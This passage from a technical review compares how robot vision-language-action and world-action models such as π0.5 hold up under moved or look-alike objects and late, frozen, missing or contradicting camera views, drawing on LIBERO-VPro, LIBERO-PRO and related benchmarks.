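*LIBERO-VPro* covers three of the five runs. π0.5 scored 97.2% in clean trials, 93.4% with the object masked and 22.3% with a same-position distractor. The masked score is an average over eight settings, including partial and temporary masks. Assuming, as before, that the settings count equally and none beat the clean score, π0.5 succeeded in at least 67% of trials with a full mask, still far above 22%. These results fit both the first and third rows of the table, and the missing "moved" run would show which row applies.

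Singh and Kanjilal (2026) nearly supply it in *RageVLA*. They ran the public π0.5 checkpoint on the Object suite with the target shifted along one of two table axes, using 200 trials per distance. The shifted scenes come from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier robustness benchmark by a different team from that of *LIBERO-VPro*.

| Shift of the target | Success, first axis | Success, second axis |
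|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

With the object moved 14 centimetres, a policy that always reached for the same spot would have failed almost every trial, because an open gripper can't compensate for an error that large. π0.5 succeeded in about 60%, so it uses the object's visible position to some extent. The zero success rates at 35 centimetres overstate the problem, because half of those trials were impossible. Either the object started beyond the arm's reach or the scene file had moved the basket off the table.

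In the same setup, π0.5 succeeded in 19.5% of trials when objects had swapped places, close to its 22% with a same-position distractor. The swapped objects may have moved a long way, so this result doesn't show that moving an object does more harm when another object takes its old place than when that place is left empty. Testing that would require comparing the two cases with objects moved equal distances.

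On a physical robot, a same-position distractor reduced π0.5's successes in ten trials from ten to one on a pick-and-place task and from ten to none on a moving task. LaWAM's successes fell from eight to none on both tasks.

### Distractors that resemble the target

The same-position distractor is one of six in *LIBERO-VPro*. Four others share the target's category, colour, shape or affordance (the way a robot can use it), while the target stays in its original position. The sixth obstructs the arm's usual path. Each figure in the table is a percentage success rate over 400 trials.

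| Model | Clean | Same category | Same colour | Same shape | Same affordance | Same position | Path obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 4.3 | 31.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 22.3 | 36.0 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 4.8 | 38.5 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 8.0 | 47.5 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 88.8 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 14.5 | 34.8 |

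π0 follows the same pattern, with 25.3% when the path was obstructed. An extra object on the table therefore does little harm by itself. The large losses come when the target has moved or something blocks the way.

A policy that always reaches for the usual place would pass the four look-alike tests, because the target is still there. The results therefore don't show that these policies are good at telling similar objects apart. A fairer test of recognition would move the target to a new place and put the look-alike in another, so that a habit of reaching for the usual place would not favour either object.

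The contact records support the explanation based on position. The gripper still mostly touched the target when distractors had a similar colour or shape, but with a same-position distractor it touched only the distractor in many more trials. Both a remembered position and mistaken identity would lead the gripper to the distractor, so these records can't fully separate the two. The "moved" run can separate them, because mistaken identity wouldn't explain a gripper closing on an empty patch of table.

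### LIBERO-PRO and the models tested since

In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues published the best-known evidence that these models memorise layouts. They modified the LIBERO tasks by changing the objects' appearance and starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, then tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task.

With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on average in all four suites. π0.5 did better, but succeeded in at most 38% of trials in any suite. When appearance or wording changed instead, most scores stayed above 90%. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory, because a policy that repeats its training movements would pass those tests too.

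In the paper's illustrated examples, the arm followed nearly the same path when the target was moved, removed or replaced with an unrelated object, and when the instruction was a string of random letters. The paper doesn't measure how similar the paths were over many trials.

Singh and Kanjilal collected the later scores from the benchmark's leaderboard and added those of their own model, RageVLA. MolmoAct and NORA are two other VLAs. The last four columns give percentage success rates with objects in swapped positions.

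| Model | Appearance or wording changed | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 38 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| MolmoAct | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| NORA | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 88 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 83 | 36 | 53 | 51 | 94 |

RageVLA is the exception, and also the only model in the table trained on demonstrations with rearranged layouts. The result comes from the company that built the model and rests on a single training run, so it needs independent confirmation.

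π0.5's averages hide an almost all-or-nothing pattern. On the Goal suite, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials on four tasks and in none on the other six. The distance an object moves depends on which objects swap places, which may explain part of this. A benchmark with only a few tasks could therefore make the same model look excellent or hopeless.

The scores for changed tasks are much weaker evidence. π0.5 scores close to zero on them, but Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task. A model can therefore receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal. They cite an independent rerun, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 scored 26% with the correct instructions, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. The position scores don't have this problem, because the instruction stays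 the same.

### A larger test of moved and hidden objects

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up benchmark from the same group, describes similar failures but more cautiously states that they "do not by themselves establish memorization". It tested 17 policies and includes most of the runs needed for the procedure. The table averages its results over the four suites, except for swapped layouts, which the Spatial suite does not have. MolmoAct2 is the successor to MolmoAct.

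| Model | Clean | Target occluded | Target moved | Objects swapped | Target moved during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 49.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 52.5 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 86.8 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 66.3 | 36.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Of these five models, FastWAM and OpenVLA-OFT act most like they are relying on a remembered position. They succeed fairly often when the target is behind an occluder, much less often when it moves, and almost never when objects swap places. LingBot-VA follows a moved target more often, but also fails after a swap. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 do best when the target has moved before the trial, and only they usually succeed after a swap.

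π0.5's 65% after a swap is hard to square with its average of 21% on LIBERO-PRO. The newer benchmark uses only two tasks per suite, and π0.5's success varies enormously between tasks. It also shifts objects by a safe distance where a direct swap isn't suitable. The selection of scenes may favour π0.5 slightly, since the team ran that model on every scene to check and correct the benchmark. The lower figure covers all 40 tasks and is probably the better guide to how π0.5 handles swapped layouts.

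The occlusion column also has limits. The occluder stands between a camera and the target, and in the published example it hides 72% of the target, so other visual evidence may remain. The benchmark has no run in which the target is both moved and hidden.

### Where the shortcut comes from

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A spatial prior is one example in LIBERO, where layouts barely change, so the instruction alone almost determines where the object is.

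Training on large mixed datasets doesn't necessarily stop a policy from relying on memorised positions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to limited variety within each of the combined datasets and to large differences between them. Suppose one laboratory always films a cup on the left of a white table and another films a bowl on the right of a wooden one. A policy trained on both could choose its movement from the colour of the table. Adding a third laboratory with its own fixed layout would make the collection larger, but the policy could still use the table's colour in the first two.

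Joint readings are another possible shortcut, because they show how far the arm has progressed along a familiar movement. This may be why RDT-1B tends to pour ingredients after missing the bowl. But joint readings are unlikely to fully explain the behaviour of the models discussed here. π0.5 almost never succeeded when Shi and colleagues blocked its access to the image, and OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well when Cui and colleagues gave it wrong position readings. A policy can rely on a memorised object position and still need the cameras to guide its gripper.

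### When the robot has to act differently

*LIBERO-VPro* also compares two kinds of change involving the same properties, whether a container is open and the pose of an object. In the first, the scene itself changes, so the container may be closed or the bowl upside down. In the second, the scene stays the same but the image becomes ambiguous, for instance because it shows the bowl both upright and inverted. The table gives success rates in per cent.

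| Model | Openness changed | Pose changed | Openness ambiguous | Pose ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.6 | 25.3 | 95.7 | 86.8 |
| π0 | 51.9 | 24.7 | 81.4 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 | 64.8 | 30.3 | 97.1 | 83.7 |
| FastWAM | 59.5 | 29.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 67.6 | 29.3 | 94.3 | 93.2 |

LaWAM averaged 41% when the scene changed and 91% when it was only ambiguous.

Physical changes to the scene reduce success more than ambiguous images do because the usual movement no longer works. A robot that must put a bowl in a closed drawer has to open the drawer first, and an overturned bowl needs a different grasp. When only the image is ambiguous, the usual movement still succeeds even if the policy ignores the ambiguous part, so a high score doesn't show that the policy understood the scene.

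Low scores after a real change also don't show that the model failed to see the difference. It may have recognised the closed drawer but never learned to combine opening it with placing the bowl. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. A simple check is to tell the robot to open the drawer and then put the bowl inside. If it now succeeds, it had the skill but didn't use it without being told to. If it still fails, the tester should check whether it can open that drawer as a separate task.

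The obstructed path raises the same question, since none of the standard demonstrations show a detour. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 20% of trials with an obstacle in the way. After further training on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, including examples with obstacles, it succeeded in 96%. This large gain from so little data suggests that π0.5 could already detect the obstacle well enough and mainly lacked training in going around one.

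### When a spatial prior is useful

A policy can sensibly rely on the layout it was trained in if that layout stays the same. In a factory cell where a fixture holds each part in the same place, the usual position may be more accurate than a camera's estimate, and the policy can still use it when the arm blocks the view.

A standard way to combine a prior with an observation makes this precise:

estimated position = w × observed position + (1 − w) × usual position

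w = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

Here σ_p is the spread of positions in training and σ_c is the typical error of the camera estimate. If the object always started within a square five centimetres wide, σ_p is about 1.4 centimetres along each axis. With a camera error of one centimetre, w is about 0.68. This weighting is best for objects that stay within the square. But if someone moves the object 14 centimetres, the estimate falls about 4.5 centimetres short, and the error grows with distance.

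Robot policies don't explicitly calculate this formula, but π0.5's gradual decline with distance looks more like such a compromise than a fixed path. If so, the policy learned something reasonable from demonstrations that varied too little. The practical risk in a fixed cell is then that the fixture is empty or holds the wrong part, which a separate sensor could check before the arm moves.

A second objection is that the distractor in the target's old place is itself an unfamiliar object and may get in the arm's way, so the test changes more than the target's position. The look-alike tests suggest that an unfamiliar object has little effect, at least when the target hasn't moved. To measure both effects, a tester could keep the target in the same new place and run trials with the distractor in the old place, with it elsewhere on the table, and without it. If all three scores are equally low,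 the problem is the target's move. If the score is low only when the distractor is in the old place, the problem is that something occupies that place.

A policy can also succeed without a cue yet rely on it when it is available. RageVLA receives a list of object positions alongside its images. When Singh and Kanjilal removed the list in the usual layouts of the Object suite, success stayed at 96.5%. When they kept the list but gave each object another object's position, success fell to 21.5%, even though the images were correct. Removing the list lowered success only when the layout changed, from 96.5% to 69% with objects in swapped positions.

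π0.5 has no such list, but a tester could do something similar with its images by erasing the bowl and drawing it in a new place in both views, while the real bowl stays where it was. If the gripper goes to the drawn bowl, the policy is following what it sees. If it picks up the real one, the position must come from the spatial prior or from traces of the bowl that the editing left behind.

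## Testing with a late, frozen, missing or contradicting camera

When one of a robot's two cameras fails, its images may arrive late, stop changing, go black or disagree with the other view. In *LIBERO-VPro*, average success fell to between 17% and 35% when one camera's images were out of date, and to between 10% and 29% when one view was missing, although the other camera worked normally. Policies trained with black frames recover much of the loss, so the working camera often shows enough to do the task. A large part of the failure seems to come from unfamiliar input. Late images add a second problem, since the policy acts on them as if they were current.

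### How to simulate each fault

The test code changes one camera's image on its way to the policy and passes the other through untouched.

- For a fixed delay, the code stores recent frames with their capture times and gives the policy an old one.
- For a freeze, it keeps repeating the frame from the moment the fault began.
- For a replay, it plays a stretch of earlier frames in order, so the picture moves but shows an earlier part of the trial.
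- For a missing view, it sends a black or other constant image, a copy of the other camera's image, or no image at all if the model accepts a single view.
- For a contradiction, both images are current, but the code edits one of them, for example to show the bowl in a different place.

A fixed delay needs a rule for choosing the stored frame. *Frame-Synchronous Hand Gesture Detection by Projected Winding Order* (2026), which describes such a buffer for video effects, picks the frame i that minimises

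| τ(i) − (t − D) |

where τ(i) is the frame's capture time, t the current time and D the requested delay. At the start of a trial no frame is old enough, so a delay of 500 milliseconds takes half a second to build up. The tester should also empty the buffer between trials, or the first images will come from the previous one.

On a physical robot, one camera's view can lag behind another's because each camera has its own stream. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) describes a setup that reads every camera in a separate thread at 30 frames a second and gives the policy the latest frame from each. Even when this works, two images can differ in age by up to 33 milliseconds. The computers recommended for that type of robot could not process more than two cameras at once.

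*LIBERO-VPro* doesn't give its simulated delays in milliseconds or steps. On a physical robot, it delays the third-person camera by one replanning cycle, the time between two predictions, which differs between systems. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's VLA, in LIBERO at 20 steps a second. Their π0.5 predicts new actions every five steps and their GR00T every eight, so one cycle would last 250 milliseconds for π0.5 and 400 for GR00T.

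### Why a late image is hard to notice

Software can recognise a black image from its pixels. A frozen image looks normal, but it repeats. The detector that Suh and colleagues use flags an image if every pixel is zero or if it exactly matches the image from the policy's previous request. A delayed or replayed stream would usually pass both checks, because each frame differs from the last and shows a plausible scene, so software needs the capture time to tell how old a frame is.

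A late image shows the gripper in an earlier position. If the gripper moves at 0.2 metres a second and the image is 200 milliseconds old, the position error is 4 centimetres (0.2 m/s × 0.2 s). The table gives the error for other speeds and image ages.

| Age of the image | Steps at 20 per second | Gripper at 5 cm/s | Gripper at 20 cm/s | Gripper at 50 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1 | 0.25 cm | 1 cm | 2.5 cm |
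| 200 ms | 4 | 1 cm | 4 cm | 10 cm |
| 500 ms | 10 | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 25 cm |
| 1,000 ms | 20 | 5 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |

Suppose the fingers are 6 centimetres from the bowl and approaching it at 20 centimetres a second. A third-person image that is 200 milliseconds old shows the bowl in the right place but the fingers 4 centimetres too far back, so the gap looks like 10 centimetres. A wrist image of the same age shows the same 10-centimetre gap, but the fingers appear in their usual place, because the camera moves with them, and the bowl appears too far away. A policy that relies on either image will move 4 centimetres too far.

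If the other camera is current, it shows the true gap of 6 centimetres. One late camera therefore creates a contradiction between views without anyone editing an image. If a policy gives the late view a weight w between 0 and 1, it acts on

gap used = e + w · v · D

where e is the true gap, v the speed of approach and D the delay. With equal weights, the policy in the example acts on a gap of 8 centimetres and overshoots by 2.

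A fixed delay does less harm when the arm slows down, and none once the arm and the objects have been still for longer than the delay. Stopping doesn't correct a frozen image, because the image never updates. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of π0.5's movement commands under camera faults with their direction in clean runs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, the median similarity was 1.00 over the first 20 steps but −0.10 between steps 50 and 79. With the wrist camera black, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.74. A robot with a frozen camera can therefore appear to work normally for a second before it goes wrong.

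Joint readings helped π0.5 little when the third-person camera was frozen. It succeeded in 5.8% of trials with them and 0.2% without them. They should have helped more, because when only the third-person image is late, they still give the gripper's current position and the image still shows a stationary bowl correctly. With that camera black, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with joint readings and 9.1% without them.

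When both views are late, the policy has no current image to correct the error. In *DEFLECT* (2026), a robot missed a cup on a conveyor belt because it reached for where the cup had been when the cameras recorded it. In *DelayOPSD* (2026), a robot working from delayed observations stopped against a drawer without opening it.

### Results by model and camera

The next table gives the success rates in *LIBERO-VPro* by camera. "Out of date" is the average over the three delays, the freeze and the replay, and "Removed" is the average over the different ways of removing a view.

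| Model | Clean | Third-person out of date | Wrist out of date | Third-person removed | Wrist removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 37.2 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 15.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 48.8 | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 0.9 | 35.0 |

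Five of the six models depend more on the wrist camera, and LaWAM depends more on the third-person camera. For π0.5, the evidence comes almost entirely from removing a view, because its scores with an out-of-date wrist view and an out-of-date third-person view differ by less than two points, which could be chance.

It is hard to judge from the averages how much delay a policy can tolerate, but they show that even the shortest delay severely hurt some models. If the five settings count equally, the success rate in any one of them is at most five times the average. OpenVLA-OFT would then have succeeded in at most 55% of trials with the shortest wrist-camera delay, and LaWAM in at most 50% with the shortest third-person-camera delay.

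In five of the 12 pairs in the table, an outdated camera image did more harm than a missing one. π0.5, for example, succeeded twice as often without a third-person view as with an outdated one. Suh and colleagues found a larger difference when the fault lasted for the whole trial. These are their success rates over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, for policies that receive joint readings.

| Model | Clean | Third-person black | Third-person frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
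|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The camera that matters more can change during a task. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69% of trials when that camera froze after the fingers had closed. When the third-person camera froze after closure, it succeeded in only 7%. GR00T showed the same order, with 26% for a frozen wrist camera and 9% for a frozen third-person camera. The robot seems to rely most on the wrist view up to the grasp, then on the third-person view to reach the plate. A test that starts the fault at the first step will therefore mostly measure dependence on the wrist camera.

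Even when two faults lead to equally poor success rates, one can be more dangerous than the other. When π0.5's wrist camera was black from the start, the robot displaced another object in 5% of trials, compared with 43% when the camera was frozen. The contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36% of trials with the frozen image and in none with the black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3% of trials with a black wrist view and 82% with a frozen one.

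The robots dropped the object more often when the wrist camera was black. When the camera went black after the fingers had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of trials with joint readings and 29% without them. GR00T dropped it in 7% of trials with joint readings and 43% without them.

### When two current views disagree

The table gives success rates in *LIBERO-VPro* for five of the six models, according to what the two views disagree about.

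| Model | Clean | Quantity | Existence | Position | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 66.4 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 69.6 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 74.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 46.3 | 67.9 |

Contradictions about whether an object exists and where it is do the most harm. An extra bowl in one view, or a drawer that looks open in one view and closed in the other, may not change the target's location, so a policy can succeed without resolving the contradiction. If the target bowl appears in two places, the policy has to choose one or aim between them.

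The result also depends on which view is wrong. Suh and colleagues stopped rendering objects in one camera's view and left the physical simulation and the other camera unchanged. π0.5 succeeded in 42.0% of trials when the objects were missing from the third-person view, but only 2.7% when they were missing from the wrist view. GR00T succeeded in 82.7% of the third-person trials and none of the wrist trials. These tests removed all the objects from a view for the whole trial, which may explain why the wrist results are so much lower than the existence scores in *LIBERO-VPro*.

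They also complicate the claim that policies need to see the gripper more than the object. With only the fingers missing from the wrist view, π0.5 still succeeded in 59.3% of trials and GR00T in 88.0% when they had joint readings. Losing sight of the objects in the camera these policies rely on most for grasping reduced success much more. Without joint readings, success with the fingers hidden fell to 25.3% for π0.5 and 12.7% for GR00T, so the claim fits somewhat better for policies that have no other source for the gripper's position.

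Suh and colleagues tested which camera a policy follows by computing its action for the same moment from four pairs of images: both current, both ten frames old, and the two mixtures. They then checked whether the action from each mixture was closer to the action from the current pair or the old pair. For example, if the wrist image is old and the action is closer to the one from the old pair, the policy has followed the wrist camera. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the policy followed the wrist camera, where 50 means no preference.

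| Stage of the task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 77.0 | 88.5 |
| Just before the fingers close | 58.5 | 79.0 |
| Carrying the object | 38.5 | 52.5 |
| Near the end | 72.3 | 70.0 |

π0.5 followed the third-person camera more often while carrying the object, which agrees with its results when a camera froze after the grasp. The robot didn't carry out any of these actions, and the analysis kept only the half of the moments at which the current and old pairs led to the most different actions. It is a measure of influence in clear-cut cases, so the percentages don't predict success rates.

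A similar test moved the target by 3 centimetres in one view. Let u₀ be the movement the policy commands when both views show the original position, u₁ the movement when both show the shifted one, and u the movement when only one view does. The influence of that view is

influence = (u − u₀) · (u₁ − u₀) / ‖u₁ − u₀‖²

A view's influence is 0 if the shift in that view has no effect and 1 if it has as much effect as a shift in both views. When the gripper was within 6 centimetres of the target, π0.5's median influence was 0.87 for the wrist view and 0.03 for the third-person view. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the medians were 0.61 and 0.38. GR00T's wrist-view influence stayed near 0.9 at every distance.

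Close to the bowl, a correct third-person image therefore does almost nothing to offset a wrong wrist image. This could explain why a late wrist camera is so harmful even when the third-person camera is current, though Suh and colleagues caution that a policy may respond differently to black or frozen images.

*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) found that, across 49 image-based policies, showing the target 10 centimetres out of place only in the wrist view lowered success by 33 points. In a separate test, masking the wrist camera lowered success by 56 points.

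### Unfamiliar input or lost information

As with hidden grippers, a black or late image removes information and is also unfamiliar to the models, since all six in *LIBERO-VPro* were trained on complete pairs of images taken at the same moment. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 15% of trials when it lost its wrist view, while the version trained without a wrist camera succeeded in 95%. Most of the drop in success therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar input.

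Suh and colleagues tested this by training new copies of both models with one camera black in 20% of the training samples. The table gives success rates on the Spatial suite, with joint readings. In the "either camera" version, each camera was black in 10% of samples, and the two were never black at once.

| Model and training | Clean | Third-person black | Third-person frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
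|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, third-person camera sometimes black | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, wrist camera sometimes black | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| π0.5, either camera sometimes black | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |
| GR00T, ordinary | 99.3 | 44.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T, wrist camera sometimes black | 98.7 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 |

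As with hidden grippers, the loss from a black camera image can be split into a part caused by unfamiliarity, which training can recover, and a part caused by missing information. The ordinary π0.5 lost 71 points when the third-person camera was black, and training recovered all of them, so unfamiliarity can account for the entire loss. It lost 73 points when the wrist camera was black, and training recovered 53. The other 20 may reflect information that only the wrist camera provides. For GR00T, training recovered 85 of the 91 points lost.

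These figures may understate the value of the missing view. The layout hardly varies within each Spatial task, so a policy that trains with black frames could learn to fall back on the bowl's usual position. Repeating the test with the bowl moved would show whether the trained copies use the remaining camera.

After training with a wrist camera that was sometimes black, GR00T succeeded in 93% of trials when that camera was black and in none when it was frozen. Lost information can't explain this gap, because a frozen image contains at least as much information as a black one, and a policy that detected the fault could ignore the image and do equally well. The old image must have misled the policy.

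In another experiment, Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty camera's features inside an ordinary π0.5 with their average over normal training images. This average contains no information about the current scene, yet when the third-person camera was faulty, it raised success from 23% to 65% for a black image and from 6% to 68% for a frozen one. For the wrist camera, it raised success from 0% to 26% when the image was frozen but made little difference when it was black (23% and 24%). These results support the unfamiliarity explanation for the third-person camera, but the explanation is less certain for a black wrist camera, where only retraining helped.

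Other training studies support the same conclusion less directly. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) cut off all three cameras of a two-armed robot for a random 10% of its action chunks. An ordinary policy fell from 14 successes in 30 trials to 2. Another policy, trained by repeatedly removing whichever type of input it relied on most, succeeded in 15 trials both with and without the interruptions. A policy trained with types of input removed at random succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials even when all cameras were on. However, that policy could also lose its instruction or motor readings in training, and it lacked another component of the method, so it isn't a fair test of dropping cameras alone.

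*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that dropping cameras during training added 4 points on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters images but doesn't remove views. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the robot's state. Hiding it from trained policies sharply reduced success, but retraining them on images alone recovered much of the loss.

A clean test of late images would need a policy trained with one camera deliberately delayed relative to the other. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) comes close. During training, it pairs current images with a memory built from older ones and tells the policy how old that memory is. With this input, a policy could in principle learn when to rely less on an old image.

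### From symptom to fault

The table lists behaviour that researchers observed under a known fault. Each symptom can have other causes, so it suggests what to check first.

| What the robot does | Fault to check first | Observed by |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for where a moving object was, and misses | Late images from all cameras | *DEFLECT* |
| Stops against a drawer without opening it | Late observations | *DelayOPSD* |
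| Makes a pushing movement without touching the object | Late third-person camera | *LIBERO-VPro* |
| Starts normally, then moves in the wrong direction, sometimes fast or into other objects | Frozen camera | Suh and colleagues |
| Opens and closes the gripper repeatedly, or closes it too early | Black camera, especially the wrist camera if the policy has no joint readings | Suh and colleagues |
| Drops an object it had grasped | Wrist camera that went black after the grasp | Suh and colleagues |
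| Makes sudden jumps | Brief loss of all cameras | Shikada and colleagues |

To check whether a faulty image caused a failure, the tester can save every image with its capture time, find the prediction just before the robot went wrong, and rerun the policy with images from both cameras that were current at that moment. If the new command differs from the original by clearly more than the variation between repeated runs on the same input, the faulty image probably contributed to the failure. If the command stays the same, the tester should look for another cause, such as an object that has moved from its usual place.

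## How world-action models compare with vision-language-action models

There is only weak evidence so far that a policy copes better with a failing camera if it can predict how a scene will change and so fill in what it can't see. World-action models (WAMs) often do well under noise and poor lighting, but in *LIBERO-VPro* all three vision-language-action models (VLAs) did better than all three WAMs when a camera view was missing. Experiments that change one component at a time suggest that training on altered images and the choice of visual features matter more for robustness than prediction does.

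### Why prediction might help

Suppose the robot's arm hides the bowl just before the grasp. A VLA with no memory must choose its next movement from images that don't show the bowl. A WAM has learned from videos in which objects pass behind others and reappear, so its forecast might still put the bowl in roughly the right place.

To do this, the model needs information about where the bowl was. LingBot-VA keeps earlier images in memory, but FastWAM acts on the current images alone. If the bowl is hidden, FastWAM has to rely on the rest of the scene or on a spatial prior, as a VLA does.

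*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the forecasts of Cosmos-Policy, a WAM built on one of NVIDIA's video generators. When the input images were noisy, the forecasts showed the moving arm without the noise. But with some unusual backgrounds, the forecasts had badly distorted shapes and colours, which would probably lead to poor actions.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed distractors less than VLAs did. It describes this evidence as "associative rather than causal", partly because its labels for the models' internal features are only approximate. It also tested only publicly released models, and only in simulation.

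### The March 2026 robustness study

Zhang and colleagues compared the two types on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark they built for two-armed robots with the same seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models. GE-Act is another WAM, and MOTUS is a hybrid that combines a video generator with a vision-language model. The overall score also includes changes to the language and background.

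| Benchmark | Model | Type | Unchanged | Viewpoint | Robot start | Lighting | Noise | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |
| | MOTUS | hybrid | 87.0 | 21.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 43.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| | π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| | X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 23.2 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 53.1 |
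| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| | Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| | GE-Act | WAM | 94.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| | X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

The world-action models handled noise, lighting and layout changes well on both benchmarks, but LingBot-VA lost 63 points when the camera was moved. Much of LingBot-VA's overall lead on RoboTwin comes from its higher score on unchanged tasks. Under the changes, LingBot-VA and X-VLA both kept about 81% of their success rate on unchanged tasks, and π0.5 kept 75%.

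On LIBERO-Plus, the VLA π0.5 scored highest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its varied robot and web training data, and argue that WAMs reach similar robustness with simpler training. Cosmos-Policy fits that argument because its developers adapted the video generator using only demonstrations of the target tasks. LingBot-VA fits it less well because its training included 16,000 hours of robot data. Without this pretraining, its score on clean RoboTwin scenes drops from 92.9% to 80.6%, slightly below π0.5's 82.7%, according to a table compiled by Yuan and colleagues.

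A model's software implementation can affect its score as much as its type does. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0 on LIBERO-Plus with a different implementation, it scored 69.4%, compared with the 53.6% published by Fei and colleagues. That difference is as large as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 on RoboTwin.

The RoboTwin scores also don't account for computing time. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds to compute each action chunk with the RoboTwin settings, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5. A faster configuration for physical robots takes 480 milliseconds, but the robustness scores don't come from that version.

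A fault in LIBERO-Plus probably puts some WAMs at a disadvantage. Clémente and colleagues found that the released software adds the disturbance settings to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks. For example, an instruction to put soup in a basket ends with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Correcting the instructions raised FastWAM's score from 51.5% to 70.8% and Cosmos-Policy's from 80.8% to 84.9%, but changed the scores of policies built on vision-language models by at most 1.4 points. If Zhang and colleagues used the released instructions, as seems likely, the true gap between Cosmos-Policy and π0.5 may be close to zero.

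### The profile in *LIBERO-VPro*

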